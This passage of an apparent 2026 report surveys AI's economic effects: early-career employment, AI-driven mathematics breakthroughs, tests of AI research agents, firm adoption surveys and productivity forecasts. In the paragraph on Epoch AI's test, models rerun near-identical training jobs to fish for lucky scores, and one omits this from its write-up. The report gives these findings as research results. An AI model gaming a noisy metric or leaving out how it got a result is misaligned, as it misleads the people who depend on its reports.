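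Studies of individual firms come closer to identifying the cause, but their results conflict. Meng and Chen cite one in which American firms that adopted AI slowed their junior hiring, in contrast to the Danish result. In another, firms that adopted Copilot, a coding assistant, hired more entry-level software engineers. Firms that adopt AI early differ from others in many ways, and researchers often have to infer adoption from job advertisements. Meng and Chen call for records of each employer's hiring and departures, linked to its earlier use of AI. Nobody has yet assembled such records for the United States.

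### How far the effect has spread

There is good evidence that AI has reduced call-centre employment, which has fallen relative to employment in similar office work, though the loss so far is small. The measured employment gap is larger for young office workers, but how much of it AI caused is much less certain.

If AI is responsible, its effects already extend beyond customer service and programming. The payroll estimate for young workers barely changes when every computer occupation is removed. In occupations with few graduates, the gap between jobs more and less exposed to AI extends to workers as old as 30, so experience may protect people less in those jobs. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) follows job losses through unemployment insurance claims. Related work by the same group found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among graduates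 exposed to AI.

The fall in employment has not reached most experienced workers. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 10 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for the whole sample. Richardson reports in *Canaries Dashboard* that employment in exposed occupations contracted in June, but one month of data is weak evidence of a trend.

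Amodei's forecast runs until May 2030. The shortfall among young workers grew by four percentage points in the 11 months to June 2026, and at that rate it would reach about 36 per cent by his deadline. That would greatly change how people start their careers, but even if AI had caused all of it, it would be less than the half he forecast. The decline would have to speed up for his forecast to come true.

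## Mathematics, research and freelance work: does progress stop where answers are hard to check?

To change much more than customer service and programming, AI has to become good at many other kinds of work. One proposed limit is that AI advances quickly where answers are easy to check and slowly elsewhere. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. A task is *verifiable* if a person or a program can check the result quickly and easily, as with a formal proof or code that comes with tests. In an *open-ended* task, the worker must decide what would count as a good answer, and may not learn for months whether they found one. A lasting gap would support the domain-bounded forecast, because much of the economy's work is open-ended.

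### Why checkable answers help

AI models are easier to train on tasks whose answers a program can check. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, so each attempt needs a score, and a program can score huge numbers of them without human help. Choosing a promising research question is harder to score, because human judges are slow and often disagree. A second model can do the scoring, but the first may then learn to get high scores without doing good work.

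A good check also lets users discard a model's failures. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1 per cent chance of answering a problem correctly on each attempt, 300 independent attempts give a 95 per cent chance of at least one correct answer, and a perfect checker will find it. Real models tend to repeat their mistakes, so the true chance is lower. An expert who accepts every correct answer but also 5 per cent of the wrong ones would accept 100 correct answers and 495 wrong ones out of 10,000 attempts, so only 17 per cent of the accepted answers would be right. This makes the model nearly useless with the expert, though it would be very useful with a perfect checker.

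Mathematicians have a nearly perfect checker in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof. A person still has to confirm that the theorem written in Lean is the one mathematicians wanted, but this can be quick. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a 199-page AI proof whose formal statement is nine lines long.

### Mathematics in 2026

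Mathematics is the clearest break from gradual change so far. In mid-2025, AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the spacing of prime numbers that was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

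In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the blogger djbinder (2026) tried to measure the change by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-mentioned problems, 32 were solved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four. Mentions are a rough guide to importance, and people contributed heavily to some of the solutions. But the annual rate was 16 times the old record, and no plausible change to the ranking would make that ordinary progress.

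One of the first important results concerned the unit distance problem, which the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among n dots on a flat sheet. A single row of dots spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives nearly 2n, because most dots have four neighbours and each pair uses two dots.

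A finer grid does better. If the spacing is a fifth of a unit, a dot has partners five steps away along its row and column. It also has partners three steps across and four steps up, because 3² + 4² = 5². Counting every direction, that makes 12 partners for most dots, and so nearly 6n pairs in a large grid. Other spacings give still more partners, but the number grows very slowly as the grid gets bigger. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than this. For any fixed ε above zero, however small, he expected the count to stay below

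n^(1+ε)

once n was large enough. In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the conjecture: for some fixed ε, there are arbitrarily large sets of dots that beat this limit. The gain matters only to theory. If ε were 0.01, for example, the factor n^ε would be just 1.15 for a million dots.

Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) calls it the first historically significant proof from an AI model, and reports that it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks.

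djbinder found that counterexamples made up only about a fifth of AI's results on the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This suggests that AI does more than find counterexamples, which a fast machine might reach by trying many possibilities. The best-known AI counterexample refuted the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. An AI model found it in July, and other people had verified it by the next morning, according to Fortune (2026).

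The failures get less attention. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. It said it had fully solved 63 per cent of the problems and proved special cases of another 27 per cent. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI's model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9 per cent. Within days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

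A fixed list of problems gives a fairer test, because nobody can leave out the failures. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. Bloom had chosen the problems for interest and difficulty, and every answer had to pass the Lean proof checker. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3 per cent.

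These low success rates are compatible with the wave of results. Leech and colleagues put the computing cost of a typical result in the October release very roughly at $100 to $1,000. When attempts are that cheap and Lean can reject a bad proof, a developer can afford to fail nine times in ten, though few businesses could use a worker who failed that often.

### What a proof changes outside mathematics

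A solved problem shows what AI can do, but it may not affect the economy for years. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of the October results. One of them speeds up the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, but by so little that he doesn't expect anyone to use the new method soon.

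The most celebrated paper in the release was a step towards the Riemann hypothesis, which followed about six weeks later. Leech and colleagues rate its practical value as "none". It removes the need for random choices in some algorithms, such as a test for whether a number is prime, but the random versions are already fast.

Aaronson expects practical uses once mathematicians understand the new ideas in all 372 cases. Understanding them could take a long time, because people read proofs far more slowly than AI now writes them. Software teams similarly struggle to review all the code their agents produce. Aaronson mentions, with little enthusiasm, that AI might also understand and apply the ideas. Cryptography is the area most likely to be affected soon, because its security depends on certain mathematical problems being hard. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer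 science*, published in August 2026, included a result related to lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to resist quantum computers.

The effects were much faster among mathematicians. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that human researchers applied the unit distance technique to another conjecture within a week. OpenAI has also offered 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the October release, but it cannot stop anyone from using a published proof.

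### Two tests of AI as a researcher

Forecasts of explosive progress depend on AI doing AI research, and much of that research is open-ended. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can do such work, using a "shadow evaluation". They gave an AI agent the main question of a good paper that was not yet public, then asked the researchers who wrote the paper to grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent could not look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

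The researchers did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each one, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing credit and full web access. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both resulting papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents first proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary by the same team. They then dismissed their own ideas after trying them on small or artificial datasets, and had given up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. The agents were instructed to get AI reviews of their drafts. In dozens of rounds, these self-reviews never recommended acceptance, and they identified many of the faults that the human reviewers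 later found. The agents added caveats in response but kept the weak design.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approach. The team includes Kapoor and Narayanan, and the summary acknowledges that their known position in the debate could have influenced the work. The agents had only six days to match months of human effort, but a later deadline would probably not have helped, since they finished with hours to spare and more than half of the $3,000 unspent. The team repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software and saw nearly all the same failures.

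*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a narrower test by Epoch AI, in which models had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. In the human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the paper on this method, each received 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

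GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading. Its technique slowed training, however, and adjusting for this reduces the figure to 15 per cent. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 reached 2 per cent, which amounts to no improvement. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training did better, GPT-6 Astra most of all, but still fell short of the original. The test covered only one human invention, so a different paper might have given quite different percentages.

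Epoch's result doesn't fit the proposed boundary neatly, because the agents did have a score to improve. But checking the score was slow and unreliable, because each measurement required a training run and scores varied by chance from one run to the next. Both models took advantage of this variation by repeating almost identical runs and keeping the best result. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, while Sol left them out of its own. A company that used these agents would have to check everything they reported.

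### The Remote Labor Index

If AI advanced only where a machine can check the answer, it would have made little progress on freelance design, video or architecture. The best evidence on such work is the *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. They collected 240 jobs that professionals had already completed, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, and left out work that depended on talking to the client. The jobs include animations, product designs, building plans, games and data analysis. An AI agent gets the same written brief and files as the freelancer. Human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would find it at least as good.

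The best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score therefore rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, on work that can't be graded by a program. Kinniment and colleagues also found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, although their 27-hour time horizon came from tasks with checkable answers.

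The table puts this result beside the other tests.

| Test | How the result is judged | Size | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adamczewski and Bloom | Lean checks the proof | 68 problems | 3% solved |
| Owen and Bye | Score after a training run | One human method | 15% of its gain, for a model that had not seen the paper |
| Kirgis and colleagues | The original authors grade a paper | Two papers | 2 out of 6 |
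| Remote Labor Index | Evaluators compare the work with a professional's | 240 projects | 41.3% at least as good |

AI did worst on the test with the most reliable check, so verifiability alone doesn't determine what AI can do. Famous open problems are much harder than most freelance jobs. The time a person needs to judge the result also seems to matter. A client can watch an animation in two minutes and see that it is wrong, while experts took days to grade a research paper properly. So freelance work may be closer to mathematics than the label "open-ended" suggests. The two research tests used models older than Fable 5.2, and nobody has yet published a repeat with the newest ones.

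Quick judgment makes an unreliable agent worth trying. Suppose a professional charges C for a job, the AI succeeds with probability p, and one attempt costs a, including the client's time to judge it. A client who tries the AI first and hires the professional if it fails pays a + (1 − p)C on average. That is cheaper than going straight to the professional whenever

a < pC

For a $200 job, a success rate of 2.5 per cent justifies spending up to $5 on the attempt. At 41.3 per cent the limit is about $83, which is enough to pay for a fairly careful check of the work. The rule holds only if the client can recognise a failure and accept the delay.

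A high score on the index still doesn't mean that an employer could hand over a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tried six models, including Fable 5.2, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. Tasks from one research group are also a narrow sample, but a freelance brief, like a benchmark task, has to contain everything an outsider needs, and an employer's requests often don't. Better models may learn to ask for missing information, but until they do, a firm that wants more from them will have to include more of that information in its written requests.

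## Company surveys: wide use, shallow use and reported results

Estimates of how many firms use AI come mostly from surveys, and they vary widely. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier estimates that range from 3 per cent of American firms in 2019 to 88 per cent of organisations in 2025. Some of that gap is real growth, but surveys done in the same country within a few months of each other also differ by a factor of two or more.

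### Why the estimates differ

The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) surveyed 3,503 British businesses by telephone between January and April 2026. Among firms with at least five staff, 32 per cent used AI, up from 16 per cent a year earlier. Yotzov and colleagues estimated that 71 per cent of British firms used AI, based on answers collected between November 2025 and January 2026.

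Much of the difference comes from how researchers count firms. Yotzov and colleagues weighted their British, American and German answers by employment, so a firm with 1,000 staff counts a hundred times as much as a firm with ten. Larger firms are also more likely to use AI. For example, an economy might have 90 firms of 10 people, nine of which use AI, and 10 firms of 500 people, seven of which use it. Only 16 per cent of the firms would use AI, but they would employ 61 per cent of the workers.

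The results also depend on how the question is worded. Yotzov and colleagues gave executives a list of technologies that included robotics and autonomous vehicles, and counted a firm as using AI if it ticked at least one. Only 41 per cent of firms used language models to write text. The US Census Bureau used to ask a much narrower question, whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services. In February 2024, 5 per cent said yes. In late 2025 the bureau broadened the question to cover any business function. The December figure was 18 per cent, but part of the increase comes from the new wording.

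People who are keen on AI may be more willing to answer surveys. ISER's *Major jump in tech adoption* describes an online survey by the British Chambers of Commerce in which about half of firms used AI, although 94 per cent of respondents had fewer than 250 staff. Businesses that answer the chamber's questionnaires may not be typical. Surveys of workers give different results again. Britain's statistics office, the ONS, cites research by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis on how many people use generative AI for their jobs.

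| Survey | Date | What the figure counts | US | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | December 2025 | Businesses, all sizes counting equally | 18% | – |
| British government | January to April 2026 | Firms with five or more staff | – | 32% |
| British Chambers of Commerce | January to February 2026 | 668 mostly small and medium firms | – | about 50% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | November 2025 to January 2026 | Firms, weighted by employment | 78% | 71% |
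| St. Louis Fed | Early 2026 | Workers using generative AI | 43% | about 36% |

Changes within a single survey are more useful for testing forecasts than any of these levels, provided the question stays the same. But growth rates also differ between surveys. The British government's figure doubled, while the figure from the Bank of England panel that Yotzov and colleagues used rose only from 61 to 71 per cent. The panel's figure could not have doubled because it started above 50 per cent.

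Firms underestimated how much their use of AI would grow. Technopolis, which helped carry out the government's 2025 survey, reported that 16 per cent of businesses used AI, 5 per cent planned to adopt it soon and 80 per cent had no plans to. If every firm had followed its plans, the share using AI would have been about 21 per cent in the 2026 survey. At least a third of the firms using AI in 2026 had therefore probably not planned to a year earlier. Yotzov and colleagues found that 75 per cent of firms expected to be using AI within three years, only six points more than already did. That forecast may well be an underestimate too.

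### Four forecasts from 16 and 32 per cent

If plans are a poor guide, a forecaster might extend the trend instead, but the result depends heavily on the choice of curve. Extending the British government's two figures, 16 and 32 per cent, in a straight line gives 48 per cent for 2027, while assuming a constant growth rate gives 64 per cent.

On an S-curve with ceiling L, the ratio of the present share y to the remaining room, y/(L − y), grows by the same factor every year. With a ceiling of 100 per cent, the ratio rose from 16/84 to 32/68, a factor of 2.47. Multiplying by 2.47 again gives a ratio of 1.16, or a share of 54 per cent. With a ceiling of 50 per cent, the factor is 3.78 and the next share is 44 per cent.

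| Curve | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 48% | 64% |
| Constant doubling | 64% | 128% |
| S-curve, ceiling 100% | 54% | 74% |
| S-curve, ceiling 50% | 44% | 48% |

All four curves pass through the two known data points, so the data can't be used to choose between them. Their forecasts differ by 20 points after one year and by 80 after two. Constant doubling gives a believable number for 2027 but an impossible one for 2028.

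Extrapolation also magnifies small errors in the data. Constant growth would give 73 per cent for 2027 if the true shares were 15 and 33 per cent, but 57 per cent if they were 17 and 31. Errors of a percentage point are quite possible in a survey of this size.

A third survey will be of limited help. A 2027 figure of 48 per cent, for example, would rule out another doubling, but it would perfectly fit both the straight line and an S-curve with a ceiling of 64 per cent. And because each of these surveys counts any use at all, even 100 per cent adoption would not show that AI had changed much.

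### An hour and a half a week

*Firm Data on AI* is more useful on how much firms use AI and what they get from it. The researchers surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Central banks ran three of the four surveys. The British and American respondents were unpaid, which is an advantage because paid online surveys of executives can attract many impostors.

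Executives said how often they personally used AI in a typical working week. About 28 per cent never did, 41 per cent used it for up to an hour, 24 per cent for one to five hours and 7 per cent for longer. To get an average, the researchers assigned 0.5, 3 and 7.5 hours to the last three groups:

0.41 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 3 + 0.07 × 7.5 ≈ 1.5 hours a week.

More than a third of that total comes from the 7 per cent who use AI most. If they averaged 15 hours rather than 7.5, the overall figure would rise to about two hours, still only 5 per cent of a 40-hour week. The researchers also asked employees, who reported similar figures of 1.8 hours in the United States and about two in Britain.

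More than 90 per cent of executives reported that AI had no effect on employment at their firms over the past three years, and 89 per cent reported no effect on productivity, which the survey defined as sales per employee. Their estimates of the productivity gain averaged 0.29 per cent over the whole period. They expected larger effects over the next three years.

| Country | Firms using AI | Executives' own use per week | Effect on jobs, past three years | Expected productivity gain, next three years |
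|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 78% | 1.7 hours | −0.09% | 2.3% |
| Britain | 71% | 1.4 hours | −0.14% | 1.9% |
| Germany | 65% | 1.4 hours | +0.07% | 0.9% |
| Australia | 59% | 1.5 hours | +0.32% | 0.9% |
| All four | 69% | 1.5 hours | about 0 | 1.4% |

The results so far are roughly what such light use could produce. Suppose people get as much done in an hour with AI as in an hour and a half without it. An employee who uses AI for 1.8 hours a week then saves 0.9 hours, or about 2 per cent of the working week. The gain in sales per employee would be smaller if people spent some of the saved time on work that brings in no revenue, as many of the Danish chatbot users probably did. An executive could easily miss a gain of that size, and would have to guess what sales would have been without AI. The survey is therefore good evidence that AI has not transformed these firms, though it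 is not a reliable measure of how useful an hour with AI is.

The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade also relies on firms' own judgments of AI's effect on productivity. Changes in headcount are easier to measure. The Next Web reports that in a separate official British survey from June 2026, only 4 per cent of businesses using AI said it had reduced their headcount.

### What executives and experts expect

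The expected gain of 1.4 per cent over three years is almost five times the gain reported for the last three, but still less than half a percentage point a year. Executives also expected AI to cut employment by 0.7 per cent, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. British firms that expected cuts thought about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people, which resembles the pattern among young American office workers. American employees instead expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5 per cent.

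Yotzov and colleagues defend the forecasts by saying that the same panels predict their own sales and hiring well, which overstates the evidence a little. In one of their comparisons, when firms expected their sales to grow 10 percentage points faster than other firms' sales, the actual difference averaged only about 5 points. Executives also have years of practice at forecasting sales and almost none at forecasting the effects of AI. British executives revised their AI forecasts quickly, too, expecting it to reduce employment over three years by 0.8 per cent when asked in early 2025 and by 1.4 per cent when asked the following winter.

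The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI specialists predicted in 2025 that generative AI would assist with 18 per cent of American work hours in 2030, up from about 4 per cent in late 2024. In a 40-hour week, 18 per cent is a little over seven hours. Use would have to grow by about a third every year to reach that level from 1.8 hours at the end of 2025.

Use among British executives grew faster than that, from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week in less than a year. If American employees' use grew by 50 per cent a year, it would pass seven hours a week in 2029. This calculation has the same weaknesses as the four curves above, but it suggests that the panel's forecast is not unreasonably high. Seven hours of assistance a week would probably bring benefits that executives notice, though employees would still do most of their work without AI.

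### Where people use Claude

Anthropic's Economic Index classifies a sample of actual conversations with Claude by task, without revealing what any one person wrote. It therefore doesn't depend on people describing their own behaviour accurately, but it covers only one company's models.

To compare countries, Appel and colleagues divided each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. In August 2025, Israel scored 7 and Singapore 4.6, while India scored 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. People in countries with low scores also used Claude for a narrower range of work. Coding made up over half of use in India, compared with about a third worldwide.

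In its report on February 2026, Anthropic (2026) measured whether use had become less concentrated. The earlier figures in this table date from August or November 2025.

| Share of use | Earlier | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten most common tasks on Claude's website | 24% | 19% |
| Ten most common tasks in software that connects to Claude | 28% | 33% |
| Twenty countries with the most use per person | 45% | 48% |
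| Five US states with the most use per person | 30% | 24% |

Most of the fall on the website has explanations other than AI spreading to new kinds of work. Programmers moved some of their work from the website to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose traffic is counted in the other category. Personal conversations also rose from 35 to 42 per cent of the total, as newer users asked about sport or home repairs. Nearly all the tasks in the February sample had appeared in earlier samples.

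AI use per person is becoming more equal across American states, though more slowly than before. Anthropic had estimated that the states would reach roughly equal use in two to five years, and now estimates five to nine. Use per person has become slightly less equal across countries.

Later figures show much the same pattern. Anthropic (2026) reported in June that computing and mathematical occupations accounted for roughly 30 per cent of Claude use but only 4 per cent of American jobs. Use was still somewhat broad, since in about 49 per cent of occupations people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks. However, a task can count towards that quarter without being common, so the figure measures where people have tried AI rather than where they depend on it.

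### The claim that 95 per cent of pilots failed

*The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report from MIT's NANDA project, claimed that 95 per cent of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. This is the most quoted statistic about AI's results in business, and newspapers turned it into the claim that 95 per cent of company pilots had failed.

The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior managers at four conferences, and reviewed more than 300 announced AI projects. They estimated that about 60 per cent of organisations had considered an AI tool built for a particular task, 20 per cent had run a pilot, and 5 per cent had put one into use with a lasting, noticeable effect on productivity or profit.

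Those figures don't support the headline. If 20 of every 100 organisations ran a pilot and five succeeded, a quarter of the pilots succeeded, and the 80 organisations that never ran one shouldn't be counted as failures. The results were much better for general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which 50 per cent of organisations had piloted and 40 per cent had put into use.

The sample is also too small for a precise figure. Five per cent of 52 organisations is fewer than three. If three had succeeded, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 1 to 16 per cent. That interval assumes a random sample, but the researchers did not choose the organisations at random. They also relied on what people told them rather than on company accounts, and allowed only about six months for results. NANDA develops infrastructure for AI agents, and the report recommended tools of broadly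 that kind as the remedy.

The report's more believable finding is that employees at over 90 per cent of the companies used personal AI accounts for work, while only 40 per cent had bought an official subscription. Managers who look for a return only on the official project will miss whatever employees gain from their personal accounts. The 95 per cent figure is not a sound estimate of the failure rate, especially for the much better models of late 2026.

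### Apollo's claim of no payoff outside technology

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, made a similar claim with better data. In October 2026 he wrote that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech". *Top economist warns AI is giving 'zero financial payoff' to many firms* (Moore, 2026) also reports his view that mainstream companies were reducing their AI spending.

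Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, reports that Slok cites flat revenue per worker and profit margins at companies in the S&P 500 share index outside the "Magnificent Seven", the largest technology firms. These figures come from company accounts, so they don't depend on executives' impressions. They also cover many companies that can afford any AI tool they want. The group includes many smaller technology firms, which makes the flat result slightly more striking.

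Profit margins are a bad measure of whether a tool is useful, though. A supermarket that uses AI to cut its costs raises its margin, but if all supermarkets do the same, competition pushes prices down and shoppers get most of the benefit. Margins also depend on other costs. Slok's August note, *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff* (2026), points out that health care margins have halved since 2015. Seven of those years came before ChatGPT, so something else was clearly driving the decline.

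Revenue per worker is a better test, but it can't detect small gains. A rise of 0.29 per cent over three years, as the executives reported, would be too small to distinguish from ordinary changes in prices and demand. Slok's figures rule out a large average gain at big American companies, but not the modest one that light use would produce, so "zero" is too strong a conclusion.

### Payoff later, or not much payoff

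The gap between wide use and small results has two main explanations. One is the productivity J-curve, which Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described in a 2021 paper of that name. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology has to redesign its work, reorganise its data and train its people. Its accounts record the wages for this work as a cost, but don't record the resulting know-how as output. Measured productivity therefore falls at first and rises later, in the shape of a J.

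For example, suppose a firm's 100 employees produce 100 units a year. Four of them spend a year reorganising the work around AI, so output drops to 96. The next year all 100 do their normal work and produce 110 units. An economist who looked only at the first year would conclude that AI had reduced productivity by 4 per cent. Productivity gains from electrifying factories were similarly delayed, although part of the delay came from owners keeping their old steam equipment. In February 2026 Slok was undecided about whether AI had a J-curve, and Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying "maybe not".

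The other explanation is that AI is useful for only a small part of most firms' work. On this view, people use it for an hour or two a week because it suits only that much of their work, and the time they spend checking its output cancels some of the benefit. More years of the same use would then add little benefit.

A J-curve requires firms to invest in reorganising, beyond giving everyone a chatbot, and many have not done so. The executives Peck spoke to said that employees reported gains while their companies saw hardly any, and that whole workflows might need redesigning. Some banks had held back because they feared hacks or liability for what an AI agent did with a customer's account. So the useful comparison is between firms that have reorganised and firms that have only bought the tools.

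The evidence from firms that have reorganised is encouraging but comes from an interested party. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. The most valuable uses often involved changing people's roles. Since all 58 companies were Anthropic's customers, the study could not show how often reorganisation fails.

In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied a company that has rebuilt much of its work around AI. Employees each produced more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts as they adopted new tools. Sales may have risen because more people wanted Claude, but the increase in contracts is harder to explain that way. Reading time became a new limit, because even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Most firms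 don't build AI models and would have a harder time reorganising around them.

Individuals seem to get better with practice, as the J-curve would predict. In Anthropic's February data, people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded about 4 percentage points more often than newer users did on comparable tasks. But Claude itself judged what counted as success, and people who had poor results may have given up before six months.

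Following the same firms for several years would give better evidence. If the J-curve is right, firms that reorganised in 2024 or 2025 should outperform similar firms that started later, and they should keep spending on AI. If AI has limited uses, the early starters will have no lasting advantage, and hours of use will level off even as models improve. A single survey can't show which is right, because productive firms were more likely to adopt AI in the first place. Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat their survey twice a year, which should help.

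The J-curve explanation also has to come with a deadline, since otherwise its supporters could explain away any number of disappointing years. A reasonable one is the end of 2028, by about which time the executives expected a 1.4 per cent gain. If firms are using AI much more by then but still report a gain of around 0.3 per cent, limited usefulness will be the better explanation.

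## Growth forecasts: Acemoglu's estimate and its rivals

Executives in four countries expect AI to raise sales per employee by an average of 1.4 per cent over three years. Forecasts for the American economy as a whole vary widely. In the lowest, AI adds less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to productivity growth, while in the highest the economy is growing by 30 per cent a year by 2040. Many of the models behind these forecasts are closely related, so comparing them shows which assumptions account for the differences.

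### Acemoglu's four numbers

The best-known low forecast comes from Daron Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024). Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won a Nobel Prize that year, estimated that AI would raise American total factor productivity (TFP) by no more than 0.66 per cent in total over ten years.

Acemoglu relies on Hulten's theorem, a rule for adding up small improvements across an economy. When an activity becomes cheaper, total productivity rises by the percentage cost saving multiplied by the activity's share of GDP. If haircuts made up 1 per cent of GDP and better clippers cut their cost by 20 per cent, total productivity would rise by 0.2 per cent. Knock-on effects, such as barbers moving to other jobs, are small enough to ignore if markets are competitive and the change is small.

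A forecaster therefore needs to know how much of the economy AI will affect and how much it will cut costs there. Acemoglu calculates each from two numbers.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work exposed to AI | 20% | GPT-4's ratings of 19,265 job tasks, weighted by wages |
| Share of exposed work that AI can do profitably within ten years | 23% | A study of computer vision |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | Two experiments |
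| Labour's share of total costs | 53.5% | National accounts |

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66 per cent.

All four inputs are rough, as Acemoglu repeatedly warns. He counted a task as exposed only if AI could affect more than half of it. He applied the computer vision figure to every kind of AI because he had no other estimate. The 27 per cent is an average of two very different results. People with ChatGPT finished short writing tasks 40 per cent faster, while customer service agents with an AI assistant worked about 14 per cent faster.

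GDP would rise by more than TFP, because better technology makes it worth buying more equipment. Acemoglu estimates that GDP would rise by 1.16 per cent over the decade, or 1.56 per cent if AI sets off a large investment boom.

He also gives a lower figure, on the grounds that the experiments covered work that is easy for AI to learn. A task is easy in this sense if success is simple to observe and depends on a few clear steps, as in boiling an egg. Finding the cause of a persistent cough is hard, because the right answer depends on the patient's history and often nobody learns what it was. An AI model then has to learn from what doctors usually do, and Acemoglu expects it to end up about as good as an average doctor. He classed 73 per cent of exposed work as easy and assumed a saving of only 7 per cent on the rest, half of what the customer service experiment found. In the formula below,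 he has converted both savings into shares of total cost:

0.046 × (0.73 × 0.144 + 0.27 × 0.037) ≈ 0.0053, or 0.53 per cent.

This adjustment has held up less well than the main estimate. Acemoglu used diagnosis as his example of a hard task, but Microsoft's system has since diagnosed difficult simulated cases far more accurately than general physicians. He acknowledged that the 7 per cent figure was a guess, and better evidence could now replace it.

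### Changing one input at a time

Because the formula is a simple product, doubling any input doubles the answer. The table changes Acemoglu's inputs separately and then changes two together.

| Change | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 0.66% |
| AI can profitably do 30% of exposed work | 0.87% |
| Labour saving of 36%, which includes an experiment with programmers | 0.89% |
| Labour saving of 80% | 2.0% |
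| AI can profitably do all exposed work | 2.9% |
| All exposed work, with a labour saving of 80% | 8.6% |

Researchers at Anthropic estimated the 80 per cent time saving from conversations with Claude. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure but starts from gains about a quarter as large (measured in logarithms), which match field trials better. People also choose which tasks to bring to Claude, so the saving on an average exposed task is probably smaller.

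Goldman Sachs predicted in 2023 that AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth for ten years, or about 16 per cent in total. That forecast is for labour productivity, which also rises when workers get more equipment. If we remove the effect of equipment using Acemoglu's conversion, the TFP gain is about 9 per cent, roughly 14 times his estimate and slightly above the last row of the table. So anyone who accepts his list of exposed tasks can reach Goldman's number only by assuming that within a decade AI will do nearly all of them, several times faster than people.

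Korinek and colleagues put the rival forecasts into a single model that runs to 2030. It has three main inputs: the share of tasks that AI can affect, the share of that work in which people use it, and the productivity gain when they do.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
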